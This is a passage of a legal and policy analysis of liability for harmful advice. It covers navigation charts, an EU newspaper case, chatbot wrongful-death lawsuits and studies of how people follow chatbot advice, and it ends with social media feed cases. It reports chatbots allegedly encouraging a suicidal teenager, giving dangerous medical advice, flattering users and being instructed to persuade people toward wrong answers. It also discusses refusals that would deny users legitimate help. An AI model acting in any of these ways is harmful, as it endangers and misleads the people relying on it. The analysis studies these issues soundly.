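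In 1975 Willard Wahlund, an off-duty airline pilot flying his own plane, decided to land at Martinsburg, West Virginia. Jeppesen's chart marked the airport "ILS", for a full instrument landing system, but the airport had only the beam that lines a plane up with the runway, not the one that guides its descent. The plane hit a ridge almost exactly in line with the runway, killing Wahlund, his father and his six-year-old son. A jury found that Wahlund had been negligent, but that the chart and Jeppesen's negligence were the legal cause of the crash.

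Jeppesen argued on appeal that it provided a service, not a product. In *Saloomey v. Jeppesen* (1983), Judge Davis rejected this because the charts, unlike an architect's plans for one client, were mass-produced and not tailored to individual customers. On this view, Jeppesen should treat accidents as a cost of production and insure against them.

The second crash happened in New York State in 1972. Jeppesen's chart of the area showed a hill of 1,991 feet but omitted a nearby one of 2,257 feet. On a snowy night, a company jet flying at about 2,140 feet, high enough to clear the hill on the chart, hit the other one. The crew had gone below the legal minimum altitude, and the jury blamed them for all the negligence. But in *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co*, Gates (1985) reversed the judgment because the trial court had refused to let the jury consider strict liability. If a jury found it foreseeable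 that pilots would fly too low, Jeppesen might still have to pay, although the crew's fault could reduce the amount.

A chart can also mislead with correct figures. After a 1964 crash near Las Vegas, the airline's insurer complained that a Jeppesen chart drew the side view and the view from above at very different scales, unlike the company's other charts. In *Aetna Casualty and Surety Company v. Jeppesen Company* (1978), trial judge Hall put 80% of the fault on Jeppesen and 20% on the airline. He reasoned that an airline's mistake endangers one plane at a time, while a faulty chart endangers everyone who flies with it. An appeals court later reversed the judgment, so the 80/20 split has no authority. Hall's reasoning still resembles the formula for expected harm, in which a small error matters more when more people use the system.

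Jeppesen also could not avoid liability by blaming the source of its data. In *Brocklesby v. United States* (1985), which *Spatial Products* (2008) summarises, the appeals court treated a Jeppesen chart as a product even though it was built on data from the Federal Aviation Administration.

### What separates a chart from a book

Sneed compared a flight chart to a compass, because both are technical tools, and the encyclopedia to a book about how to use a compass. He added that software might belong with the compass if it "fails to yield the result for which it was designed". Mass production does not distinguish the charts from the encyclopedia, since Putnam sold identical copies of the encyclopedia too.

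The comparison is somewhat unfair to the mushroom pickers, who used the encyclopedia as a tool. They looked up what they had found and ate it if it seemed safe from the book's description. They could have consulted an expert first, whereas a pilot in cloud can't check the chart by looking at the hill. But most people buy a field guide so that they don't have to find an expert.

A better reason for the distinction is that courts can check a chart against a standard. Jeppesen's own manual required staff to show the highest points near an airport, and the chart broke that rule by omitting the hill. Few books have such a specification. Strict liability for charts also poses very little threat to free expression, because people don't use airport charts to argue for unpopular ideas.

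By these tests, AI advice falls on both sides. An app that labels photographed mushrooms "edible" or "poisonous" is close to a compass, because it has a single task and a botanist can check its answer. A hospital's sepsis alert is also close to a compass. A chatbot that discusses foraging, recipes and folklore is closer to the encyclopedia. But one chatbot can do both in one conversation, and a user who uploads a photograph and asks "Can I eat this?" wants the kind of answer the mushroom app gives.

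Davis's test is harder to apply to a chatbot. Each answer is tailored to the user, which makes it look like a service, but no professional does the tailoring. The developer supplies the same model to millions of people and can insure against its mistakes, as Jeppesen could.

### The horseradish column

The EU's leading case began on 31 December 2016, when the Austrian newspaper *Kronen-Zeitung* printed a herbal remedy for rheumatic pain. The author advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, but the text should have said two to five minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours and suffered a toxic skin reaction. She sued the publisher, and Austria's Supreme Court asked the EU's top court whether the newspaper was a defective product.

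The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held that the newspaper was not a defective product. According to its *Judgment in Case C-65/20* (2021), the advice was a service and the newspaper only its medium. Only a product's inherent characteristics can make it defective, and the advice was not one of the newspaper's because it concerned horseradish, not the newspaper's own presentation or use. *VI v KRONE* (2021) quotes the law then in force, which defined a product as any movable item, plus electricity.

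The Court had drawn a similar distinction before. 2TG's *Is advice in a newspaper a product?* (2021) describes a case in which a faulty heated mattress burned a boy during surgery. The hospital had bought the mattress from a supplier and was only a service provider, so strict product liability did not apply to it. The comparison is imperfect because the mattress's manufacturer could be strictly liable, whereas nobody was strictly liable for the horseradish column. *Product Liability for Information products?*, a commentary in a European law journal, calls the Court's result correct but does not accept all of its arguments.

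Both courts protected the publisher because of what it had supplied. The readers' choices to try the remedy and eat the mushrooms played no part in the CJEU's or Sneed's reasoning, and neither court treated them as intervening acts. The CJEU left open whether the woman could claim on other grounds, such as carelessness.

### When careless advice creates a duty

The best-known English case on careless advice is *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963). An advertising agency, Hedley Byrne, wanted to know whether a client could pay its bills. The agency's bank asked the client's bank, Heller, which answered that the client could meet its ordinary business commitments. The client then went into liquidation, and the agency lost about £17,000.

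The House of Lords held that an adviser can owe a duty of care even without a contract, if the adviser takes on responsibility for the advice and should know that the other person will reasonably rely on it. The agency's decision to keep working for the client was therefore part of the reason for the duty, whereas in *Kennedy* the drug user's free choice ended the supplier's responsibility. The two decisions are compatible because the man who injected the heroin knew what it was, while the agency didn't know that the bank's answer was wrong.

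Hedley Byrne still lost, because Heller had given the reference "without responsibility". Many chatbots carry a similar notice that they can make mistakes. British legislation now limits such disclaimers, and a business can't use one to avoid liability for death or injury caused by its carelessness.

Later English cases also require the adviser to know roughly who will rely on the advice and for what purpose. That rule protects a newspaper columnist more than a chatbot's developer, since a chatbot answers one person's question, which often reveals the purpose. A developer would reply that it never sees the question. Courts would then have to decide whether a company can take on responsibility for an answer that none of its staff has read.

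A rejected loan applicant has a different problem, because the bank relied on the credit score and she did not. The House of Lords dealt with a similar problem in *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), holding that an employer who writes a careless reference can owe a duty to the former employee, even though only the prospective employer reads it. A ranking of job candidates serves much the same purpose as a reference, so *Spring* may be a better precedent for people judged by software than the cases about books.

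### Warning the doctor instead of the patient

One American rule does shield a company because a professional stands between it and the person harmed. Under the learned intermediary rule, the maker of a prescription drug can usually meet its duty to warn about the drug's risks by warning the doctor. If the doctor forgets to tell the patient, the patient generally can't sue the maker for failing to warn. Courts reason that a doctor knows the patient's history and can weigh the risk for that person.

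The rule seems to offer good support for a lighter tier for software that advises doctors, but it has conditions. The maker's warning must be adequate, and it does not excuse a contaminated batch of the drug. Courts have also refused to apply the rule where nobody exercises individual judgement, as in some mass vaccination programmes. The American Law Institute's restatement of product liability requires the maker to warn patients directly if it has reason to know that doctors won't be in a position to reduce the risk.

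A notice that a diagnostic program performs poorly on patients over 80 would be a warning in this sense, but a wrong diagnosis would not, because it gives the doctor false information about the patient without any sign of the error. The rule protects a company that has told the professional what they need to know, which is roughly what FDA's fourth criterion for exempt software requires of developers. But the experiments with radiologists suggest that an explanation does not always help doctors notice mistakes. A developer that knew its users rarely caught a certain error would have a weak claim to the rule's protection.

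### Software as a product in the EU

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 law applied in the horseradish case and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until December 2026 to write it into national law, according to Sirris' *EU product liability rules*, a guide for technology companies. They may not make their rules stricter or looser than the directive's unless it allows them to.

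The directive makes software a product, whether people install it or use it online, and its preamble treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Recital 13 adds that "information is not, however, to be considered a product", and gives the content of e-books and media files as examples. The legislators thus kept the result of the horseradish case. Sirris tells companies that the directive removes all doubt about software and AI, but it removes the doubt only about the program.

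Some other passages come close to separating systems that act from systems that advise. A digital design file that controls a 3D printer is a product, so its supplier can be strictly liable if the printed part injures someone. A written guide to carving the same part by hand would be information. Both might contain the same wrong measurement, but a machine carries out the file's instructions, while a person carries out the guide's.

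Other parts of the directive cover things that only inform people. A live traffic feed in a navigation system counts as a component of that system, although the driver decides where to turn. A smoke alarm that fails to sound is defective, although it only warns people, who must then leave the building. The exclusion of information therefore can't exempt every advisory system.

### Where an AI answer falls

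Suppose the horseradish mistake of writing "hours" instead of "minutes" appeared in different places after the new rules took effect. The directive's wording suggests these results, though no court has yet ruled on them.

| Where the wrong time appears | Strict liability? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A newspaper column or e-book | No | It is information |
| The instructions on a jar of horseradish paste | Probably | Instructions count when judging whether the paste is safe |
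| The timer of a heated pad that switches itself off | Probably | Faulty software makes the pad unsafe |
| An app sold for timing herbal treatments | Probably, but open to dispute | The software fails at its one job |
| An answer from a general chatbot | Unclear | It is both information and the output of software |

A developer defending its chatbot would start with recital 13. It would argue that the user reads text on a screen, as with an e-book, and that it would be odd to treat a sentence as a product because a machine wrote it. Sneed's worry about free expression also applies, because a developer facing strict liability might make its chatbot refuse most medical questions, including those it would have answered correctly.

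An injured user has a good reply based on the horseradish case. The Court treated the advice as separate from the newspaper's inherent characteristics because the advice did not concern the newspaper's presentation or use. A chatbot's answers, by contrast, come from the model, and producing them is the software's purpose. The preamble also refers to software "causing damage through its execution" and states that manufacturers remain liable for products they designed to be able to develop unexpected behaviour. The sentence excluding information appears only in the preamble, which helps courts interpret the law but can't override its articles. Article 4's definition of a product includes software and has no exception for the information software provides.

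The user's argument seems stronger for a wrong answer the model made up than for one it copied accurately from a bad website. In the second case, the software worked as designed and the mistake was someone else's. But Jeppesen could not rely on that excuse, and users often can't tell which kind of mistake they are seeing. The CJEU will probably have to settle the question.

If the answer counts as part of the product, a later human decision gives the developer little protection. Under recital 55, a third party's contribution to the harm should not reduce the liability for a defective product. A patient injured because a doctor followed defective software could therefore claim the full amount from the developer. Courts can reduce the award if the injured person was careless, so a user who ignored obvious signs of danger might receive less. A general warning will not protect the developer either,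 because under recital 31 a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

Under the directive, an injured person can claim only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property unless it is used only for work, and the loss or corruption of data that is not used for work at all. The directive does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. The applicant whom a bank's software wrongly ranks last therefore has no claim under it, even if the software is plainly a product. Many of the harms from scoring and ranking are excluded in this way, which leaves them to data protection law, discrimination law and ordinary negligence claims.

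### The abandoned AI Liability Directive

Those ordinary claims over information are harder to prove because they fall outside the new product directive, which helps claimants in two ways. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If the technology makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court must also presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely.

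In 2022, the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help with claims based on fault. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a developer's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

People harmed through AI advice may have lost little, because the proposal's preamble excluded cases in which the system only gave information or advice that a person took into account before acting. The Commission reasoned that the harm could then be traced to the person's decision, so AI made the cause no harder to prove. That is true of the last step. If a doctor prescribes the wrong drug on the advice of software, everyone can see what the doctor prescribed. But the patient may also need to know why the software recommended the drug, and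 the doctor probably can't tell them.

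## Chatbot advice: lawsuits over deaths and experiments with users

Families in the United States are suing chatbot developers over the deaths of people who confided in chatbots or followed their advice. Most of the families rely on product liability law, so they have to overcome the rule that information is not a product and the objection that the user acted last. Courts have allowed several of these cases to go ahead but have settled neither point. Experiments give a better idea of how often people act on a chatbot's advice, though mostly in settings where nobody could get hurt.

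### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for chatting with invented characters. Megan Garcia sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, in October 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. She also sued the company's two founders and Google, which had employed them before they started the company and rehired them in August 2024.

Garcia alleged that Sewell became addicted to the app within months and felt he had fallen in love with a character based on *Game of Thrones*. His therapist, who did not know about the app, blamed social media for his decline. In his last messages, he asked the character what it would think if he came home right then, and it urged him to. He fatally injured himself moments later.

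In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), the defendants asked the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida to dismiss the case. A judge deciding such a request must assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, and the court's May 2025 order does so throughout. The court let most of the case proceed.

The judge treated the app as a product where Garcia's claims concern defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". The alleged defects included the lack of age checks and of a way to report problems. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman calls this distinction "completely nonsensical", because nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what it does. He also argues that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, forbids the government to require age checks online. The US Supreme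 Court weakened that argument a month later when it upheld age checks for pornographic websites.

The distinction works reasonably well for a missing age check, which a developer can add without changing the chatbot's answers. It is much less useful to someone who got wrong dosage advice from a chatbot, because the only defect is in the content.

Character Technologies argued that its chatbot's output is protected speech that users have a right to receive. The judge agreed that the company could invoke its users' rights, but was "not prepared to hold" at this stage that the output is speech. She thought the company had compared the app to video games and social media without explaining how it resembled them. Goldman replies that words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only open question is who the speaker is. The free-speech organisation FIRE warned in its *Proposed Amicus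 Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) that the issue matters well beyond this case because people use AI to find information and create knowledge.

Goldman seems right about the definition, but that definition would not decide the case. A patient can sue a doctor for malpractice for talking them into stopping a vital medicine, even though the doctor used only words.

American courts have traditionally treated suicide as an intervening act that breaks the chain of causation, with exceptions such as when the defendant had a duty to look after the person or caused the loss of control that led to the death. None of Garcia's claims failed on this ground. The judge dismissed only a claim that the defendants had intentionally inflicted emotional distress, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. In a passage that Goldman quotes, the judge held that the defendants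 had created "a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the app, which establishes a duty to take care. Garcia would still have had to prove at trial that the app caused the death.

Hart and Honoré's test would probably not have protected the company either. It requires a free and informed choice, and Sewell was a child whose therapist had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder.

Google neither made nor distributed the app, so it was further removed from the harm. The judge also let the claims against Google proceed, because Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built there and that Google tailored its cloud services to the app maker's needs. The order relies on Google's allegedly close involvement, so it is narrower than the outcome Goldman fears, in which anyone who supplies a model could become liable for other companies' apps.

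Google and Character Technologies agreed to settle the case in January 2026, before it reached a jury, and the court dismissed it (JURIST, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*, 2026). The order therefore remains one trial judge's preliminary view of unproven allegations.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. It was the first lawsuit of its kind against the company. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the complaint alleges that ChatGPT cut Adam off from his family when he talked about his mental health and became his "suicide coach".

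The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* makes seven claims. Two allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT badly, and two allege that it failed to warn users. Each pair has one claim under strict product liability and one for negligence. The negligence claims could survive even if the court decides that ChatGPT is a service rather than a product. The other three are an unfair competition claim, a wrongful death claim and a claim on behalf of Adam's estate.

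OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's death resulted, at least in part, from his own "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT. It said its terms barred people under 18 from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and barred anyone from using it for self-harm. It also said that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that his suicidal thoughts had begun long before he used it.

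The argument from the terms is the weakest of these. In product liability law, misuse generally protects a manufacturer only if it was unforeseeable, and a ban in the terms suggests that the company had foreseen it. OpenAI's own figures also suggest that the misuse was foreseeable. In October 2025 it estimated that 0.15% of its 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent each week. OpenAI published the estimate six months after Adam died, so the Raines would still have to show what it knew earlier. They allege that its systems had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm.

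The evidence that ChatGPT urged him to seek help is more useful to the defence. If a jury believes a warning appeared more than 100 times and changed nothing, it may doubt that better warnings would have saved him. The family can reply that a warning does little if the conversation then continues as before.

An order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) groups the Raines' case with other California lawsuits, and one San Francisco court handles them together before trial. In July, lawyers for the families told the judge that the number of cases could soon rise from about two dozen to 50 or more (Swift, 2026, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*). By 1 December there were 33 (The San Francisco Focal, 2026, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*). It was still an open question whether ChatGPT is a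 service, as OpenAI argues, or a product, as the families argue, who say its designers put emotional intimacy ahead of safety.

### Who acted last in the newer lawsuits

The later cases involve harms other than suicide. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering off the medicine that kept her alive. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a pastor's claim that ChatGPT's wrong medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, led him to delay seeing a doctor until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs. In Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a woman alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 attack at Florida State University that killed her husband.

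An intervening-act defence would fare very differently in these cases, even if all the allegations are true.

| Alleged role of the chatbot | Last human act | Strength of the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Designs a dangerous schedule for reducing a medicine | The patient follows it | Weak, if she did not know the danger |
| Gives wrong advice about symptoms | The user delays seeing a doctor | Weak for the same reason, but his own carelessness could reduce the award |
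| Encourages a suicidal teenager | The teenager ends his life | Disputed, because age and illness make the choice less free |
| Helps a gunman plan an attack | The gunman shoots | Strong, because he knew what he was doing and intended it |

In the shooting case, a court that applied Hart and Honoré's test would probably treat only the gunman as the legal cause. Under a foreseeability test, the result would depend on what he had typed into ChatGPT. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

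A federal judge has noted that the type of harm can matter in a failure-to-warn claim. The family of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and then himself, alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt their federal case in favour of a related one in the Californian courts. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, he reasoned that a failure to warn depends on the specific risks a company knew about, and that OpenAI may have known different things about self-harm and about harm to others. He did not decide whether ChatGPT caused either death.

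*AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), published in a Minnesota law journal, predicts that causation is likely to decide many negligence cases and will depend heavily on the facts of each one. A jury might have to read months of conversations and judge what a troubled person would have done without them.

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, mainly alleging that it falsely claimed its products were safe and reliable. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice among the states' examples. Because the central charge concerns what OpenAI told its customers, the states may not have to prove that a particular answer caused a particular death.

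### New statutes on causation and product status

California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule matters for a system like Michigan's MiDAS, which made fraud findings by itself. It does little to help the Raines, because OpenAI blames the user rather than the autonomy of its software. The law expressly lets defendants present evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people.

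The AI LEAD Act, a bill in the US Senate, would help families more. It would apply product liability law to AI systems and let people harmed by chatbots sue the developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. OpenAI could no longer avoid product liability by arguing that ChatGPT is a service, but families would still have to prove that it was defective and that the defect caused the death. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before new members take their seats in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

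### What a single case can show

In 2025, a medical journal published an unusually clear case of harm from chatbot advice. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, by Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he spent three months using sodium bromide he had bought online instead of table salt. He arrived at hospital convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him, and then began to hallucinate. His blood contained about 1,700 milligrams of bromide per litre, compared with a normal maximum of about 7. He spent three weeks in hospital.

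The doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT. When they put a similar question to an older version, its reply listed bromide as a possible substitute for chloride. The reply included a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning, so ChatGPT may have given the man an answer that was correct for a purpose other than his.

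The report shows that such harm is possible but not how often it happens, because nobody counts the people who asked about salt and got a sensible answer, or got a bad one and ignored it.

The lawsuits have the same limitation, and it is also hard to tell from them whether the chatbot caused the deaths. More than 720,000 people die by suicide every year, according to the World Health Organization. If ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users died by suicide at the world's average rate, about 70,000 of them would do so each year even if the chatbot had no effect. Some would have mentioned their plans to it. A troubling transcript is therefore weak evidence that the person would have lived without the chatbot, although that may well be true in a particular case. Chatbots may also have contributed to more deaths than the 33 lawsuits cover, since many families never read the conversations.

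### The Oxford experiment

Unlike case reports, experiments can compare people who use a chatbot with similar people who do not. In the best-known experiment on medical advice, *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public*, Bean and colleagues (2026) at the University of Oxford gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios, such as one about a young man who develops a terrible headache on a night out. They asked participants what might be wrong and how urgently the person needed care. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models or to a control group, whose members could use any method and mostly searched the web.

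| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a model did no better than the control group on either task, and they were less likely to name a relevant condition.

Much of the models' knowledge was lost in their conversations with participants. The model named a relevant condition at some point in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the exchanges. Some of the loss happened before that, when participants left out important symptoms, but more happened afterwards, when they failed to pick the right suggestion out of several. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. When two participants described nearly the same symptoms of a brain haemorrhage, the model told one to rest in a dark room and the other to get emergency care.

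The participants rejected correct answers along with wrong ones, which is evidence against the idea that people filter a model's output well. The harm from rejecting correct advice is the second product in the fuller formula for expected harm, and a regulator who looked only at the model's own score of 94.9% would miss it. Simulated patients did not reveal the problem either, which suggests that developers need to test medical chatbots with real people.

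The experiment has two main weaknesses. Participants were acting out a scenario, and someone with a real headache might describe it more fully or take the answer more seriously. The three models also date from 2024. Newer models know more medicine, but a model that already scored 95% by itself had little to gain from that. A model that asks better questions and gives one clear recommendation would help more.

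### How often people follow personal advice

In a British government study, *People Readily Follow Personal Advice from AI but It Does Not Improve Their Well-Being*, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 adults talk to a chatbot for 20 minutes. Some discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group had a casual conversation. Of those who received advice, 75% later said they had followed it. After two to three weeks, their well-being was no higher, on average, than the control group's.

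If people followed wrong advice 75% of the time too, by the earlier arithmetic a chatbot would need only about 1.3 times as many uses as an acting system to do more total harm. But 75% is probably too high for wrong advice. The advice people received rarely broke safety guidelines, so the figure mostly reflects how often they follow reasonable suggestions. It also relies on their own reports, and someone who had already planned to exercise more could honestly say they had followed the chatbot's advice to do so.

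### Flattery and persuasion

Chatbots can also affect what people do by agreeing with them. Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than humans did, including when users described deceiving or harming someone. They also ran two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either flattered them or did not. Those who talked to the flattering version became more convinced they were right and less willing to make up with the other person.

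Participants also rated the flattering answers as better and were more willing to use that chatbot again. A developer that trains its model on users' ratings may therefore make it more flattering without intending to. This happened to OpenAI in April 2025 with an update to ChatGPT, which it withdrew within days because the new version was too agreeable. The experiment measured participants' intentions right after the conversation, but not how many of them never apologized.

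In another experiment, described in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025), Schoenegger and colleagues paid people small sums for correct quiz answers while a partner tried to talk them into a particular answer. When the partner argued for a wrong answer, participants chose it about 46% of the time if the partner was a language model and about 35% of the time if it was a person, who could also earn a bonus for succeeding. The 46% figure is close to a measure of how often people follow a chatbot's wrong answers, but the researchers had told the model to mislead people. A chatbot that is simply mistaken might argue less skilfully, though people might also be less suspicious of it.

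*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) reports tests of 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. The training and instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make their factual claims less accurate. Such changes would raise both the error rate and the follow rate in the formula for expected harm. However, the study measured opinions on political issues, and people often hold an opinion without acting on it.

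### What people would lose

OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. No study has measured how often the answers harm or help them, so the rates in this example are invented. If one answer in 10,000 were dangerous and one user in ten followed it, 400 people a day would be harmed. If a good answer led one user in 10,000 to see a doctor in time, 4,000 people a day would benefit. A regulator who counted only the harm would have a strong case for heavy duties, but would not know how much of the benefit those duties might remove.

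Developers can most easily reduce their legal risk by making their chatbots refuse to answer. A chatbot that declined all questions about medicines might have protected the woman with epilepsy, if her parents' account is correct. It would also turn away someone who wants to know at midnight whether two painkillers are safe together. Many of these people would search the web instead, and in the Oxford experiment, participants who did that did at least as well as those who used a chatbot. Refusals may do more harm to people who cannot phrase a good search or who need an explanation in simpler language.

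Persuasion can also help people. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs Through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand had 2,190 Americans talk with a language model that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A rule against persuasive chatbots would have to distinguish this model from the quiz partner that argued for wrong answers, although both used much the same technique.

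Chatbots may even help people in the same position as some of those in the lawsuits. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested a purpose-built therapy chatbot on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. After four weeks, symptoms of depression had fallen by about half on average among depressed users, much more than among those still waiting for access. The waiting group received no alternative treatment, so part of the difference may come from having something to talk to. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in if someone was in danger. That was practical with 210 participants, but a general chatbot with 1.2 million users a week who show signs of suicidal planning would need an enormous staff to do the same.

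## Social media feeds: harm from ranked content

A chatbot usually answers a question, but a social media feed shows people posts they haven't asked for. Other users write the posts, and the platform's recommender system selects and ranks them for each person. Courts disagree about whether the platform should be liable for harm that follows. Experiments on feeds have found small effects or none, but the largest platforms have billions of users, so even a small effect could add up to a lot of harm.

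### How a feed ranks posts

When someone opens an app, the platform's software predicts how that person will respond to each available post. As Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, platforms mostly choose posts that they expect to produce views, clicks, watch time and other engagement. In a simple version, the software multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company has set, then adds up the results:

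**score = click weight × chance of a click + watch weight × expected minutes watched + reply weight × chance of a reply**

Suppose a click has a weight of 10 and a minute of watching has a weight of 1. The table uses invented predictions to show what happens to three posts when the company raises the weight of a reply from 5 to 30.

| Post | Chance of a click | Expected minutes | Chance of a reply | Score with reply weight 5 | Score with reply weight 30 |
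|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friend's holiday photo | 30% | 0.2 | 2% | 3.3 (first) | 3.8 (second) |
| Cooking video | 15% | 1.0 | 1% | 2.55 (second) | 2.8 (third) |
| Angry political post | 10% | 0.3 | 12% | 1.9 (third) | 4.9 (first) |

The political post moves from last place to first, although neither the posts nor the user's tastes have changed. Real weights can be just as uneven. In ranking code that Twitter (now X) published in 2023, a predicted reply, even an insulting one, counted 27 times as much as a predicted like.

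People do not always enjoy what they engage with. Stray and colleagues cite a study in which Twitter users felt angry or sad when they read political tweets the platform had recommended. They also cite a field experiment showing that toxic content attracts more engagement.

A feed is only partly an advisory system. The user decides whether to open a post or scroll past it, but nobody decides whether that post should appear on that person's screen, and autoplay starts videos without the user choosing them. A violent image can therefore distress someone before they have made any choice about it, while someone who is hurt copying a dangerous stunt from a video has chosen to copy it.

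### The inquest into Molly Russell's death

Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, died by suicide in November 2017. In the months before, she had viewed thousands of posts about depression, self-harm and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest, according to *Molly Russell’s family call for urgent changes to online safety* (2022), a statement from Leigh Day, the family's solicitors.

In September 2022, the coroner, Andrew Walker, found that the platforms' algorithms had led to "binge periods" of images, videos and text, "some of which were selected and provided without Molly requesting them". He concluded that the material had probably harmed her mental health and "contributed to her death in a more than minimal way".

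The last phrase reflects a legal threshold. Serjeants Inn (2024), a London barristers' chambers, explains that a coroner can find that something contributed to a death only if it more likely than not made more than a minimal contribution. Online content could meet that test even if depression was the main cause.

An inquest in England establishes how someone died and cannot decide who is legally liable. The coroner could therefore recognise that the feeds contributed to Molly's death without asking whether her own act relieved the companies of responsibility. Her family went too far when they said the conclusion meant that technology platforms had been "formally held responsible" for a child's death.

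The companies' witnesses disagreed about how dangerous the posts were. Pinterest's head of community operations admitted that the site was "not safe" when Molly used it. Meta's head of health and wellbeing conceded that two of the posts shown at the inquest broke Instagram's rules, but she thought the vast majority of what Molly had viewed was safe.

Judging posts one at a time can miss the effect of ranking. One post about despair might comfort a depressed teenager by showing her that others feel the same, while hundreds in a row might convince her that nobody recovers. No author chose that sequence, and every post in it could follow the platform's rules.

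Walker sent the government and four social media companies *Molly Russell* (2022), a report intended to prevent similar deaths. He called for a review of the algorithms that provide content, LBC reported, and asked the government to consider an independent regulator, according to Leigh Day's *Molly Russell coroner calls on social media companies to take action* (2022). Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 now requires platforms to stop children from encountering posts that encourage suicide or self-harm.

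### Anderson v. TikTok

Nylah Anderson was ten when TikTok's "For You" feed showed her a video of the "Blackout Challenge", in which people choke themselves until they pass out. She copied it and died. Her mother sued TikTok. A lower court dismissed the case, but the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived part of it in *Anderson v. TikTok, Inc.* (2024).

The lower court had relied on Section 230, a 1996 federal law that generally protects online services from liability for what other people post. TikTok had not made the video. But earlier that summer, in *Moody v. NetChoice*, the US Supreme Court had described selecting and ordering posts as a platform's own expressive activity, which the First Amendment protects. Judge Shwartz reasoned that if the feed is TikTok's own speech under the First Amendment, it is also TikTok's own speech under Section 230, which protects platforms only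 from liability for other people's speech. The ruling might have been different if Nylah had found the video by searching for it.

Judge Matey reached a similar result with a narrower argument. He thought Section 230 protected TikTok for hosting the videos but not for knowingly recommending them. The complaint alleges that TikTok knew several children had died attempting the challenge and that its algorithm was still sending the videos to children. Matey's approach seems better suited to ranking because it depends on what the company knew about the danger, and a court can apply it without deciding whether an algorithm's recommendations count as speech.

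The algorithm predicted that the video was likely to interest Nylah, and she watched it, so the recommendation was accurate by the algorithm's measure. The error rate in the formula for expected harm therefore has to include a feed's harmful recommendations even when they predicted the user's behaviour correctly. A company could increase this kind of harm by making its predictions more accurate.

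Nylah's decision to copy the video would not be an intervening act under Hart and Honoré's test, because she was a young child who, as Matey wrote, "likely had no idea what she was doing". But the appeals court decided only that Section 230 does not block the claims over TikTok's recommendations. Her mother would still have to prove that TikTok was at fault and that the recommendation caused the death.

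### Taamneh and the argument that ranking is too remote

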